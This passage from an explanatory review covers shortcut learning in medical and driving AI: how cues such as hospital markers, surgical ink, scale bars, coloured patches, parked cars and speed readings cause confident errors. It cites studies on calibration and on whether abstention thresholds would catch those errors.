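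There is some direct evidence that disease models respond to markers. *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, a blog post about the work by one of the researchers, shows heat maps from a network trained on NIH images to detect disease. For an enlarged heart, the network relied on the heart, the side marker and a label reading "PORTABLE". For pneumonia, it sometimes gave a negative weight to the suspicious part of the lung and a positive weight to the edges of the image. These are a few selected examples, and a heat map is weaker evidence than changing the marker and measuring how the answer changes.

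### What the study can tell us about confidence

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every probability a model gave would not change its AUROC, so the figures above cannot show whether its errors were confident.

Zech and colleagues also published calibration plots, which compare predicted risk with the actual rate of pneumonia. A perfectly calibrated model has a slope of 1. The Mount Sinai model had a slope of 0.047 at NIH, so a ten-point rise in predicted risk, in percentage points, went with a rise of only about half a point in the actual rate. The NIH model had a slope of 10.4 at Mount Sinai, so the actual rate rose much faster than the predicted risk.

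If the model gave any NIH images a high risk of pneumonia, the slope of 0.047 implies that some of those predictions were confident errors. Only 1.2% of NIH images showed pneumonia, so nearly all of the high-risk predictions would have been false alarms, and a confidence threshold would not have filtered them out. The study does not report how many there were.

But these would not necessarily be shortcut errors. Each of the two models was trained on data from a single hospital, so neither could have learned to use the hospital as a cue. Even a model that used only the lung would be badly calibrated if it were trained on data where a third of patients had pneumonia and then applied to a population where about 1% did.

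The joint model could use the hospital as a cue, which could greatly change its confidence. Suppose the lung's appearance on an X-ray multiplies the odds of pneumonia by ten. At Mount Sinai, where the odds start at about 0.52 to 1, this raises the probability of pneumonia to 84%. At NIH, where they start at about 0.012 to 1, it raises the probability to only 11%. A model that had learned both rates perfectly would therefore diagnose pneumonia with 84% confidence at Mount Sinai and rule it out with 89% confidence at NIH. Both answers would be well calibrated at the hospitals where the model was trained, but at a third hospital its confidence would depend partly on which of the two the images happened to resemble.

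Evidence that an error was confident doesn't show that a shortcut caused it, as an example from the blog post illustrates. The network gave one patient with pneumonia a 5% probability of having it, mostly because of the edges of the image. If it had to choose the more likely label, it would predict "no pneumonia" with 95% confidence and be wrong. But the edges had pushed the score in the right direction, since 5% was well above the average of 1.2% and higher than the score of nearly every other image. The score was low mainly because the disease was rare, and the shortcut made the error slightly less confident.

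The study provides strong evidence that networks used the hospital as a cue, and fairly good evidence that this made them less accurate at other hospitals. It did not test abstention or measure how many of the resulting errors would pass a confidence threshold. Later work on pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) has tested abstention.

### Treatment as a cue

Treatments can be cues too, like the chest drains in Kina and Petersen's experiment. Zech and colleagues warn that a model may learn to detect the drain because it is easier to see than the collapsed lung. In an emergency department, the model could then miss patients who have not been treated yet, who most need the diagnosis.

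Zech and colleagues argue this point without testing it, but Kina and Petersen's results support it. With their training data, an untreated patient whose lung gave no clear evidence would start with a score of 0.75 for "healthy", and any further cue for "healthy" could push that wrong answer above a threshold of 0.8.

Testing at a second hospital may not expose this problem, because doctors insert chest tubes there too. Doctors everywhere also order bedside X-rays with portable scanners for patients who are too ill to move, so a model that associates these scanners with pneumonia might do well at many hospitals. According to the blog post, such a model would add little for a doctor who ordered the X-ray to see what was in the lungs. A model could have high overall accuracy at every hospital while failing on untreated patients.

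### COVID-19 and data from two sources

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers built training sets by taking images of infected patients from one source and images of uninfected patients from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) examined what models learned from such data.

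DeGrave and colleagues' first dataset combined 112,120 NIH images of uninfected patients with 408 COVID-19 images that volunteers gathered from scientific publications and websites. The second should have offered fewer shortcuts because all its images came from the same region of Spain. However, the uninfected images came from one hospital and the COVID-19 images from several, and the two sets covered different periods. Networks trained on either dataset had an AUROC above 0.99 on new images from the same sources. When the researchers tested each network on the other dataset, AUROC fell to 0.76 in one direction and 0.70 in the other.

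The researchers checked several other explanations for the drop. It also occurred in simpler models and in models trained to detect only COVID-19 instead of many conditions at once. The researchers also tested whether the published images might have shown more obvious disease, since people choose striking cases for publication. The drop remained when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

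The researchers then ran a counterfactual test, swapping the side markers between an infected patient's X-ray and an uninfected patient's. The network's output was in log odds, where 0 means a probability of 50% and each unit increase multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The table converts the results into probabilities.

| X-ray | Change | Log odds before | Log odds after | Probability of COVID-19 before | Probability after |
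|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninfected | marker from the infected patient | −13.86 | −0.01 | 0.0001% | 49.8% |
| Infected | marker from the uninfected patient | 10.00 | 4.37 | 99.995% | 98.8% |
| Uninfected | shoulders moved to the top corners | −11.24 | −4.77 | 0.001% | 0.8% |

In the first image, the marker multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect, so the result was not simply due to altering the image. The shoulders also affected the prediction, apparently because they sat higher in the COVID-19 images.

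However, changing a single cue did not produce a confident error in any of the three examples. The first change took the network from near-certainty to almost exactly 50%, where any reasonable threshold would make it abstain. In the other two cases, the network kept its correct answer with about 99% confidence. The test still shows clearly that the network used the markers and that they strongly affected its confidence.

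Several cues together might be enough to reverse a classifier's diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues trained a second kind of network to redraw X-rays of uninfected patients to look like those of infected patients, and vice versa. The classifiers reliably gave the redrawn images the opposite diagnosis. But the redrawing changed the lungs as well as the markers and borders, so we can't conclude that the spurious features alone would have reversed the diagnosis.

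Some of the remaining accuracy on the other dataset may also have come from shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had passed front to back or back to front, even in images from new hospitals. If either is correlated with COVID-19 in both datasets, a model can use it and still pass an external test.

More careful data collection can remove some of these cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks designed to detect particular shortcuts in COVID-19 datasets. The networks found differences in sharpness and contrast between the infected and uninfected images in COVIDx, a widely available dataset assembled by computer scientists. Three datasets curated by medical professionals had no such differences, though that result doesn't cover markers or the patient's position.

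### Do newer models still encode the hospital?

Many medical image classifiers now start from a foundation model, a large network that developers train once on a huge collection of images and reuse for many tasks. The foundation model turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a much smaller classifier learns to diagnose from those numbers. If the embedding contains information about the hospital or scanner, the classifier can use that information as a shortcut.

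Recent embeddings of chest X-rays contain information about the hospital and scanner. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 public models on 20,000 X-rays from three American health systems. A simple classifier using the embeddings could identify the scanner's manufacturer, out of 15, with 85.7% accuracy on average, compared with 31.9% for always guessing the most common manufacturer. It could identify the institution, out of 37, with 46.6% accuracy, compared with 20.3% for always guessing the most common institution. This is far below the near-perfect accuracy in Zech and colleagues' study, but choosing among 37 institutions is harder than choosing among three, and these networks had no special training for the task. The experiment shows that a diagnostic classifier could use this information, but not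 that one would.

There is also evidence of errors in pathology, where models examine images of stained tissue. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) used ten models to embed 2,000 small images of five cancer types from five medical centres. A simple classifier using the embeddings from one model, Phikon-v2, could identify the centre with 99.3% accuracy but the cancer type with only 83.0%.

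They also introduced a robustness index. For each image, they found the 50 others with the most similar embeddings and counted how many had the same cancer type and how many came from the same centre. They summed each count over all the images, then divided the cancer-type total by the centre total. An index below 1 means that the centre affects the embedding more than the cancer type does. Nine of the ten models scored below 1, and the other, Virchow2, scored 1.2.

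To see whether this led to errors, de Jong and colleagues used a classifier that gives each image the most common label among its nearest neighbours. When it misclassified an image, they checked which centres the neighbours with the wrong label came from. If the centre had no influence, one in five of these neighbours would have come from the same centre as the image. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did. The classifier's wrong answers come from these neighbours' labels, so this is fairly direct evidence that similarities between images from the same centre led to mistakes.

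Kömen, de Jong and colleagues tested 20 models in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026) and found weaknesses in all of them. Models trained on more data tended to be more robust, according to the summary of this work in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), but correcting for differences in staining and between centres did not fully remove the drop in performance from one centre to another.

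*Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models* (Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing confidence. The team scanned the same 384 breast cancer slides on five scanners, so any difference in a model's output had to come from the scanning, not the patient or the laboratory. They compared 14 models, using classifiers trained on a separate collection of slides to predict tumour grade and three routine biomarkers. AUROC stayed largely the same across scanners, but calibration varied, and none of the models was reliably robust. Newer and larger models were not consistently better.

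A change of scanner can alter a model's confidence without altering how it ranks slides. Suppose one scanner adds 1 to the log odds of a positive result on every slide. The order of the slides stays the same, and so does AUROC. But confidence in a positive answer rises from 75% to 89%, while confidence in a negative answer drops from 75% to 52%. With a confidence threshold of 80%, the model would now answer on the positive slide, where it used to abstain, although the tissue is identical. If that answer is wrong, the change of scanner has turned an abstention into a silent failure.

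Thiringer and colleagues report that the best decision threshold depends on the scanner, and *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026) reports that a fixed threshold therefore catches a different share of positive cases when the scanner changes. But these thresholds determine whether a slide is called positive, not whether the model abstains. The scanner was also not necessarily a shortcut in training, since a model's scores can shift on a new scanner even if no scanner was associated with a particular diagnosis.

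For chest X-rays, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) measures calibration directly, with models trained on images from one hospital and tested on 25,000 from another. The scanners, patients and disease rates all differ between the two hospitals, so a loss of calibration could not be attributed to the scanner alone. To isolate shortcut errors that abstention would miss, researchers would need to vary how strongly the hospital predicts the disease, as Zech and colleagues did, and record the confidence of every wrong answer.

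## What do rulers and ink marks do to skin-cancer classifiers?

Shortcuts are easier to test in skin-cancer classifiers than in X-ray models, because a researcher can photograph a mole, draw on the skin beside it and photograph it again. Researchers at Heidelberg tested a commercial classifier this way, and in one case the ink changed a confident correct answer to a confident wrong one. There is much less evidence for the field's best-known example, a classifier that relied on rulers.

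### The ruler story

The classifier in the story came from Stanford University, where Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues trained a network on about 129,000 images (*Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*, 2017). The network did about as well as dermatologists on lesions that had a biopsy result.

Roberto Novoa, a dermatologist on the team, later told The Daily Beast, apparently in the same year, that dermatologists tend to measure a lesion only when it worries them. Rulers in the team's images were therefore associated with cancer, and the algorithm was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture contained one. *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (Narla, Kuprel and colleagues, 2018), a short reply to two letters in a dermatology journal, made the same observation and is the source that later writers usually cite.

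Neither account reports the number of images with rulers, the size of the effect, or a test of the same lesion with and without a ruler. The remark is credible because it came from people who had worked with the data, but it is not a measurement. It also doesn't support the popular claim that the network detected rulers instead of cancer.

*Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) reports a little evidence from another network. Software painted artificial skin over random parts of skin-lesion images. In a few cases the paint happened to cover ruler markings, and the predicted probability of cancer dropped.

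### Scale bars on 130 lesions

*Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance* (Winkler, Sies and colleagues, 2021) reports the kind of test that the ruler story lacks. The study used Moleanalyzer-Pro, a commercial classifier trained on more than 150,000 images. The classifier gives each lesion a score from 0 to 1, and the manufacturer counts 0.5 or more as suspicious, according to *Market-approved convolutional neural network tasked with classifying skin lesions* (Miller, Stapelberg and colleagues, 2025).

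The test set had 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, all photographed through a dermatoscope, a magnifying lens with its own light. The researchers digitally added scale bars from different manufacturers to make six altered copies of each image. They then measured sensitivity, the share of melanomas that the classifier flagged, and specificity, the share of benign moles that it cleared.

Without a scale bar, the classifier flagged 20 of the 23 melanomas (87.0% sensitivity) and wrongly flagged 13 benign moles (87.9% specificity). Four of the six scale bars cut specificity to between 0% and 43.9%. The mildest of these produced 60 false alarms, and the worst made the classifier flag every benign mole. Sensitivity stayed between 87.0% and 95.7% and did not change significantly with any of the bars.

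Two of the bars also significantly lowered AUROC, from 0.953 without a bar to 0.848 and 0.520. At 0.520, the scores were almost useless for telling which lesions were melanomas. But at least two of the four bars that greatly reduced specificity had no significant effect on AUROC. They apparently pushed many moles over the cut-off, while most melanomas still scored higher than the moles. A clinic could compensate for such a bar by raising the cut-off, if it knew the bar was in the picture and how far it moved the scores.

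None of these figures shows how many of the false alarms would have passed a confidence threshold.

### The same mole with and without ink

An earlier study by the Heidelberg group, *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), does give some scores. Doctors often mark a suspicious lesion with gentian violet, a purple surgical ink, before removing it. Julia Winkler and colleagues photographed 107 benign moles before and after marking the skin with this ink. They tested the classifier on these pictures and on pictures of 23 melanomas with and without markings. They also cropped the marked images to remove the ink.

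| Images | Melanomas flagged (of 23) | Benign moles cleared (of 107) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 22 (95.7%) | 90 (84.1%) | 0.969 |
| Marked with ink | 23 (100%) | 49 (45.8%) | 0.922 |
| Cropped to remove the ink | 23 (100%) | 104 (97.2%) | 0.993 |

The ink raised false alarms from 17 to 58. Melanomas made up 56% of the lesions the classifier flagged on unmarked skin but only 28% on marked skin. The average score of the benign moles rose from 0.16 to 0.54.

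One of the benign moles scored 0.001 unmarked, 0.981 marked and 0.001 cropped. If we read the scores as probabilities, the classifier went from 99.9% confidence that the mole was benign to 98.1% confidence that it was a melanoma, and back. Even a rule that abstained below 95% confidence would have accepted all three answers, including the wrong one.

This one mole supports all three claims about shortcuts. The score changed with the ink, so the classifier was using it. The classifier was right without the ink and wrong with it, so the ink caused the error. The classifier was also highly confident in its wrong answer.

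Together, the two comparisons leave the ink as the only plausible explanation for the difference in scores. The marked and unmarked pictures are separate photographs, so the lighting or angle could have differed slightly. But the cropped picture comes from the marked photograph, so it would have kept any such difference, and it still scored 0.001. Cropping also removed some of the surrounding skin, but the unmarked picture included that skin and scored 0.001 too.

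In DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 experiment, the side marker multiplied the predicted odds of disease by about a million, but the probability started at about one in a million and so ended near one half. The ink multiplied the predicted odds of melanoma by only about 50,000, yet it produced a confident error because the starting probability was higher, at one in a thousand. Whether abstention will catch an error therefore depends on the starting score as well as on how far the cue moves it.

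We can't tell from a single mole or from the averages how common such errors are. The average score of 0.54 is possible if nearly all of the 58 false alarms scored close to 1 and the other 49 moles scored close to 0. It is also possible if most of the false alarms scored between 0.5 and 0.8, where an 80% threshold would have stopped them.

The study also doesn't establish why the classifier reacted to ink. It raises the possibility that ink was more common beside melanomas in the training images, which fits how doctors use it. Cropped images produced 3 false alarms, compared with 17 for the original unmarked photographs. Something else near the edges of the pictures may also have been raising the scores, or the classifier may do better when the lesion fills more of the frame.

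### False alarms and missed cancers

Doctors mark or measure a lesion when it looks suspicious, so ink marks and rulers are both associated with melanoma. They therefore mislead a classifier only when the lesion is benign, by causing a false alarm. This explains why specificity fell sharply in both Heidelberg studies while sensitivity held steady or rose slightly.

A missing cue could also mislead a classifier. If it has learned to associate ink with melanoma, it might give an unmarked melanoma a lower score, much as a model that relies on chest drains might miss a collapsed lung before treatment. In the ink study, the classifier missed one of 23 melanomas when the skin was unmarked and none when it was marked. This is weak evidence, because the difference is a single lesion and the classifier also caught all 23 after cropping.

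With only 23 melanomas, neither study could have detected a small loss of sensitivity. In the scale-bar study, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity without a bar was 67.9% to 95.5%. A cue that made the classifier miss one more melanoma in ten would have added only two or three missed lesions, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The direction of an error matters for abstention because the consequences differ. If a classifier confidently labels a benign lesion "melanoma", a doctor will usually examine it again or remove it, and laboratory tests will show that it is benign, though the patient will have had a fright and perhaps an unnecessary operation. If the classifier confidently labels a melanoma "benign", doctors may not examine it again. For a clinic that used a classifier to decide which patients could go home, the more dangerous shortcut would be one that relied on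 a cue associated with benign lesions.

### Coloured patches beside benign moles

Many pictures in the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), the most widely used public collection of skin-lesion images, contain such a cue, a large, brightly coloured patch on the skin beside the mole. According to *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (Penzel and Denzler, 2025), the patches come from a study of moles in children. The archive has many other possible cues, and *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) lists rulers, ink, plasters, hair and dark corners among the spurious features that a model might use.

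In the version of the archive that Nauta and colleagues downloaded, 8,973 of 19,298 benign images (46%) had a patch, and none of the 2,506 malignant images did. The bias-conflicting group, malignant images with a patch, was empty, so measuring worst-group performance on a test set from the same archive could not have exposed the shortcut.

Nauta and colleagues trained a standard image network on the archive. They then created the missing cases by copying patches from benign images into 361 test images of malignant lesions, leaving out any where the patch overlapped the lesion. They also replaced the patches in benign images with artificial skin. Finally, they repeated both tests on a second network, trained on the same images with every patch painted over. Both networks classified a lesion as malignant if its predicted probability of malignancy was at least 0.4.

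| Test images | Correct, trained with patches | Correct, trained without patches |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, original patch | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Benign, patch painted over | 78.8% | 99.3% |
| Malignant, original image | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Malignant, patch added | 19.1% | 51.2% |

When a patch was added, the number of cancers the first network detected fell from about 320 to 69. To check that the patch hadn't just hidden something useful, the researchers painted artificial skin over the same area instead, and the large drops in probability did not occur.

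Many of these errors also seem to have been confident. Based on the distribution of its scores, the researchers describe the first network as "very confident" that the malignant lesions with patches were benign, but they do not report how many would have passed a particular threshold. Even so, such errors are dangerous, because when a patch leads the network to score a cancer as confidently benign, nothing in the score would prompt a second opinion.

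The second network was trained on images without patches, so it could not have learned to associate them with benign moles, yet adding one still cut its sensitivity from 83.9% to 51.2%. Nauta and colleagues suggest that the patches were too unlike its training data for its predictions to be reliable. A counterfactual test can therefore show that a cue causes errors without showing that the model learned to rely on it. The same doubt applies to the Heidelberg studies, which had no comparison model trained on images free of ink and scale bars.

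The two networks also differed in confidence. The second network's scores for the altered images clustered around the cut-off, so a confidence threshold would stop many of its errors. In this experiment, at least, a network's errors were more confident when the object was familiar but misleading than when it was unfamiliar.

Penzel and Denzler separated learned from unlearned reactions more cleanly. They trained four types of network on ISIC images, once with patches in half of the benign images and once with none. They gradually blended patches into ten melanoma images, using five patches for each, and tracked the output. When trained with patches, all three convolutional networks switched from "melanoma" to "healthy" on average. The fourth network, a vision transformer, reacted less than half as strongly and on average kept the right answer. The networks trained without patches barely reacted.

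That last result conflicts with the large drop in Nauta and colleagues' second network. One possible reason is that they adjusted only the final layers of a network trained on everyday photographs and froze the rest. Penzel and Denzler found that networks with settings learned from everyday photographs reacted more to the patches than networks they had fine-tuned on patch-free skin images. The frozen layers may have kept a general sensitivity to bright colours. The sample of ten images was also small, and the researchers chose only melanomas that the networks had classified correctly.

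### How much did the patches help on ordinary tests?

The patches helped ordinary test scores less than these experiments might suggest. In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) trained one network on the whole archive and another only on images without patches. Both had an AUROC of 0.93 on the full test set, and they scored 0.87 and 0.88, respectively, on test images without patches.

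Both networks therefore did better when the test included patches, even though one was trained without them. This is probably because the moles beside the patches are easy to recognise as benign, as Nauta and colleagues also suspected. Their results support this explanation. Their second network classified 99.3% of these moles as benign after the patches were removed, but only 58.6% of the benign moles that had never had a patch.

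Estimates of how much networks depend on the patches also vary. In *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), a network trained on the archive did no better than chance on benign images once the patches were gone, whereas the first network in Nauta and colleagues' study still classified 78.8% correctly.

Penzel and Denzler's accuracy figures show more clearly how a test on same-source data can favour the model with the shortcut. On test images that included patches, one of their convolutional networks scored 92.2% when trained with patches and 88.3% when trained without them. On test images without patches, the version trained with patches scored 83.9% and the version trained without them scored 88.1%.

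Most doctors will never put a coloured patch beside a melanoma, so the experiments matter more as a demonstration of how a cue for "benign" can affect a classifier. But Nauta and colleagues warn that the archive's link between patches and benign lesions might not hold in a clinic, where someone may place a colour chart beside a lesion before anyone knows the diagnosis.

### A recent test in Australian clinics

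The Heidelberg results come from older versions of a single product, and its makers may have changed how it handles ink and scale bars. Miller and colleagues tested a more recent version at two clinics in Queensland, on patients recruited between 2021 and 2024. Doctors photographed 373 lesions they suspected were melanoma, then removed them for lab examination. The doctors didn't look at the classifier's score until after the consultation, so it could not influence their decisions.

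The classifier flagged 72 of the 114 melanomas, a sensitivity of 63.2%, and cleared 139 of the 259 other lesions, a specificity of 53.7%. American and European studies of the same device had reported sensitivities between 81.6% and 97.1%. The choice of lesions may explain some of the gap. Every lesion in the Australian study had worried an experienced doctor, so the sample lacked the obviously harmless moles that raise specificity. Three-quarters of the melanomas were also at the earliest stage, before they had grown into deeper layers of skin.

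The study did not vary ink or rulers, so the 42 missed melanomas are not evidence of a shortcut. They show that this classifier can miss cancers in practice. The Heidelberg studies, with 23 melanomas each, could hardly measure this. The published counts group all scores of 0.49 or lower, so they do not show how many of the missed melanomas a confidence threshold would have sent to a doctor.

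## Do driving systems rely on context in the same way?

Models that interpret street scenes can rely on surrounding objects, much as skin-cancer classifiers rely on ink. For example, a model may use parked cars to tell the road from the sidewalk. Models that plan a car's movements can also learn to copy what the driver was already doing instead of reacting to the road. Few studies of either problem measured confidence, so it is unclear how many of the errors would pass a confidence threshold. Abstaining is also harder for a car than for a medical classifier, because the car keeps moving after the model abstains.

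### When does context become a shortcut?

Context is often good evidence. Pedestrians are more common at crossings than elsewhere, and cars are mostly found on roads, so a good model should use both facts when the view is poor.

Suppose a camera picks up a blurred upright shape, and pedestrians are four times as likely as posts to produce such a blur. At a crossing where pedestrians and posts are equally common, the shape has an 80% chance of being a pedestrian. On a stretch of road where posts outnumber pedestrians by 20 to 1, the chance is 17%. Both figures can be perfectly calibrated. But a pedestrian who crosses on that stretch is a bias-conflicting case, and the model will classify her as a post with 83% confidence, which is above an abstention threshold of 0.8.

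Context should hardly matter when the view is clear. If the image were 10,000 times as likely to come from a pedestrian as from a post, the chance of a pedestrian would be 99.8% even away from a crossing. If context changes a model's answer about something in plain view, the model may therefore be relying on a harmful shortcut.

### Erasing cars from street scenes

In *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018) looked for this sign by erasing objects from photographs. They tested a segmentation model, which labels every pixel, for example as "road" or "sky". The photographs came from ADE20k, a general collection of indoor and outdoor scenes, so the model was not part of a driving system.

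The researchers removed one kind of object at a time and used a second network to fill the gap with plausible background. They then compared the labels on the rest of the picture before and after the removal. They used intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area the two regions cover. An IoU of 1 is a perfect match. They counted a category as affected if its IoU changed by more than a set amount.

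Removing cars affected the labelling of road in 21% of cases and of sidewalk in 22%. In one picture, the model labelled part of the scene as sidewalk once the car was gone, although there was no sidewalk. The patches that replaced the removed objects are unlikely to explain these changes. If they had confused the model, removing any object should have caused trouble, but for most categories only the removal of a few specific objects affected the labelling.

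Some of this dependence on context is reasonable. Removing a plant affected the labelling of its pot in 50% of cases, but an empty pot does look like a bin. A road, however, looks the same with or without a car on it, so its label should not depend on the car.

Shetty and colleagues also compared real photographs with and without cars. The table gives the IoU for the standard model and for a second model they trained partly on pictures with objects erased.

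| Model | Category | With cars (258 pictures) | Without cars (149 pictures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | road | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Standard | sidewalk | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Trained with erased objects | road | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Trained with erased objects | sidewalk | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The extra training reduced how often erasing an object affected the labelling, to 9% of cases for road and 14% for sidewalk. But the second model still did much worse on photographs without cars. So reliance on cars probably explains only part of the standard model's drop, and the photographs without cars may be harder for other reasons.

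IoU depends only on the final labels, so these results do not show how confident the model was about the pixels it got wrong. A related test on classifiers that name the objects in a picture gives some indication of confidence. When Shetty and colleagues erased the keyboard from one picture and left the monitors, the keyboard classifier gave a score of 4.67. When they erased the monitors and left the keyboard, it gave 1.99. If these are raw scores, as their size suggests, the classifier was 99% confident that the picture contained a keyboard after the keyboard was erased, and 88% confident when only the monitors were erased.

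That is one selected example, but the wrong ordering was common. In 34% of cases, the classifiers scored a picture without the object higher than at least one picture that had the object but lacked something that usually appears with it. For computer mice, the figure was over 90%, even though the mouse classifier did well on the standard test.

### The right outline with the wrong label

A segmentation model can also find an object and misname it. In *Right Regions, Wrong Labels*, Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues (2026) call this a label flip and measure how often a misleading background causes it. They use birds, cats and dogs instead of traffic, which lets them control the strength of the cue.

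One of their datasets adapts Waterbirds so that the model has to outline each bird and label it as a landbird or a waterbird. The other contains photographs of cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors. For each dataset, they built one training set in which the background gave no information about the animal and another, of nearly the same size, in which the background matched the animal 95% of the time. The test images contained all four combinations of animal and background in equal numbers. They trained two types of network in four ways, which gave eight models for each training set.

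With the 95% correlation, the bird models could still find the birds but more often got the kind of bird wrong. They gave the wrong bird label to between 10.0% and 12.6% of bird pixels, up from between 3.6% and 6.1% with uninformative backgrounds. The share of bird pixels they mistook for background rose much less, from at most 3.7% to at most 4.5%.

The results for cats and dogs were less clear. The share of flipped pixels rose in six of the eight models and fell in the other two. The test set was also smaller, with 125 images per combination compared with 642 for the birds.

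Achara and colleagues then checked whether the models were uncertain when they flipped a label. For each pixel that a model assigned to an animal, they took the probabilities of the two animal labels, rescaled them to add up to one, and calculated the entropy. This measure of uncertainty is 0.69 when the labels are equally likely and 0.20 when one has a probability of 95%. They averaged the entropy over the animal's pixels in each image, ranked the images by this average and divided them into ten equal groups.

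Flips were rare among the images with the lowest uncertainty and far more common among those with the highest, so a system that referred its most uncertain images to a person would catch many of these errors. But training on strongly correlated backgrounds made flips more common and also produced them among images with lower uncertainty, where abstention was less likely to catch them.

This is the best evidence in this area on whether uncertainty reveals context errors, but the study ranked images instead of setting a threshold, so its results do not give the selective accuracy at any particular coverage. Averaging can also hide a confident mistake. If a model labels a whole animal with high confidence but gets a tenth of it wrong, the image will still have a low uncertainty score.

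### Causal confusion in planning

A driving system also has to decide what to do. Developers often train it by imitation, using recordings to teach the model to predict a human driver's actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates how this can go wrong with an imaginary car whose camera films both the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on when the driver brakes. The model learns to brake when the light is on, instead of when a pedestrian steps out, even though braking causes the light to come on.

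Such a model could be extremely confident when it fails. Suppose a one-minute recording has ten frames per second, the driver brakes once for two seconds, and the light follows the brake by one frame. The driver is not braking in 579 of the 580 frames where the light is off, so a model that sees the light off can be 99.8% confident in not braking. A model that copies the light is right in 598 of the 600 frames. One of its two errors is harmless, because it only brakes for one frame too long. The other is in the first frame of braking, when the light is still off. On the road, the light comes on only after the model brakes, so the model never brakes.

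A driving model's actions change what its cameras show, so a cue that was reliable throughout the recordings can stop working as soon as the model takes control, even on the same road. An X-ray classifier does not face this problem, because its answer on one image does not affect the next image.

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea in simpler settings, including the video game Pong. They trained one model on ordinary screens and another on screens with a small number in the corner that showed the player's previous action. The second model predicted the expert's moves better in recordings it had not seen, but it scored lower when it played the game.

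They also reproduce another team's results from a realistic driving simulator. A model that received the car's recent path predicted recorded driving better than one that did not. But when driving, it averaged 6.5 collisions and 2.9 interventions, compared with 3.4 and 1.3 for the other model. The collision counts varied a lot, so the exact ratio is uncertain. Copying past actions would explain both the better predictions and the worse driving, but neither experiment measured confidence.

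Driving systems still have this problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a version called the inertia problem, in which a model that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. It also mentions that some researchers dispute the diagnosis of causal confusion and instead blame the shift in data that feedback causes. On either view, nobody has shown that a fix for one version works for another. Xing, Luo and colleagues found a similar problem in robots in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025), where a robot could link its actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore its instructions.

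### Newer models that plan from video

Many recent systems are end-to-end, meaning developers train one model to turn camera images into a planned path. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *CausalVAD* that context can mislead these models at several stages. A model might recognise pedestrians partly by the pushchairs that often accompany them. If other cars in the training data brake mostly at junctions, it might also learn to brake at every junction and react too late when a car brakes elsewhere.

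These examples are plausible, but Tang and colleagues did not test them one by one. Their main experiment tested a different cue, the car's own speed. They gave false speed readings to VAD-tiny, an existing end-to-end model, and compared its planned path with the one a human driver had taken. Changing the speed reading from the correct value to zero raised the average error from 0.74 metres to 6.94 metres and the collision rate of the planned paths from 0.44% to 4.02%.

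The model clearly depends on the speed reading, and a false reading causes errors. But speed is also a legitimate cue, because it limits where a car can be three seconds later, and a false reading would probably disturb a good planner too. The new model that Tang and colleagues designed to avoid shortcuts was more accurate overall, yet its error also grew about ninefold, from 0.54 to 4.80 metres, when they set the speed to zero. These tests measured distances and collisions, so they cannot show whether either model was confident in its bad plans.

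Other new systems reason in words before they act. Developers hope this will make them respond to the causes of danger, and some train them to consider what would have happened if a cause had been absent. Oh and Lee (2026) tested this approach, known as counterfactual reasoning, in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*. They trained five models that process video and language on videos of traffic accidents, once with the counterfactual step and once without it.

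The researchers then took frames from before each collision and masked either the object that caused the accident, an irrelevant object or a patch of background. People changed their decisions most often when the cause was masked. The models changed theirs about equally often for all three masks. One model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, changed its decision in 46% of cases for each kind of mask when trained without counterfactual reasoning. When trained with counterfactual reasoning, it changed its decision in 52% of cases for the cause, 55% for an irrelevant object and 52% for the background.

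This is good evidence that the decisions did not depend specifically on the cause of the accident, but it does not identify a shortcut. If removing part of the background changes a model's decision half the time, the model may be unstable rather than reliant on any particular cue.

Counterfactual reasoning also made the models more cautious, whether or not there was danger. In videos of normal driving, versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B trained with it chose to stop or slow down in 61% to 69% of cases, compared with 12% to 25% for versions trained without it. Oh and Lee found that entropy was higher with counterfactual reasoning too. Their entropy measure reflects how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words during training. It does not show how confident the model is in a decision to brake, or how often that confidence is justified.

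### What happened in the Tempe crash?

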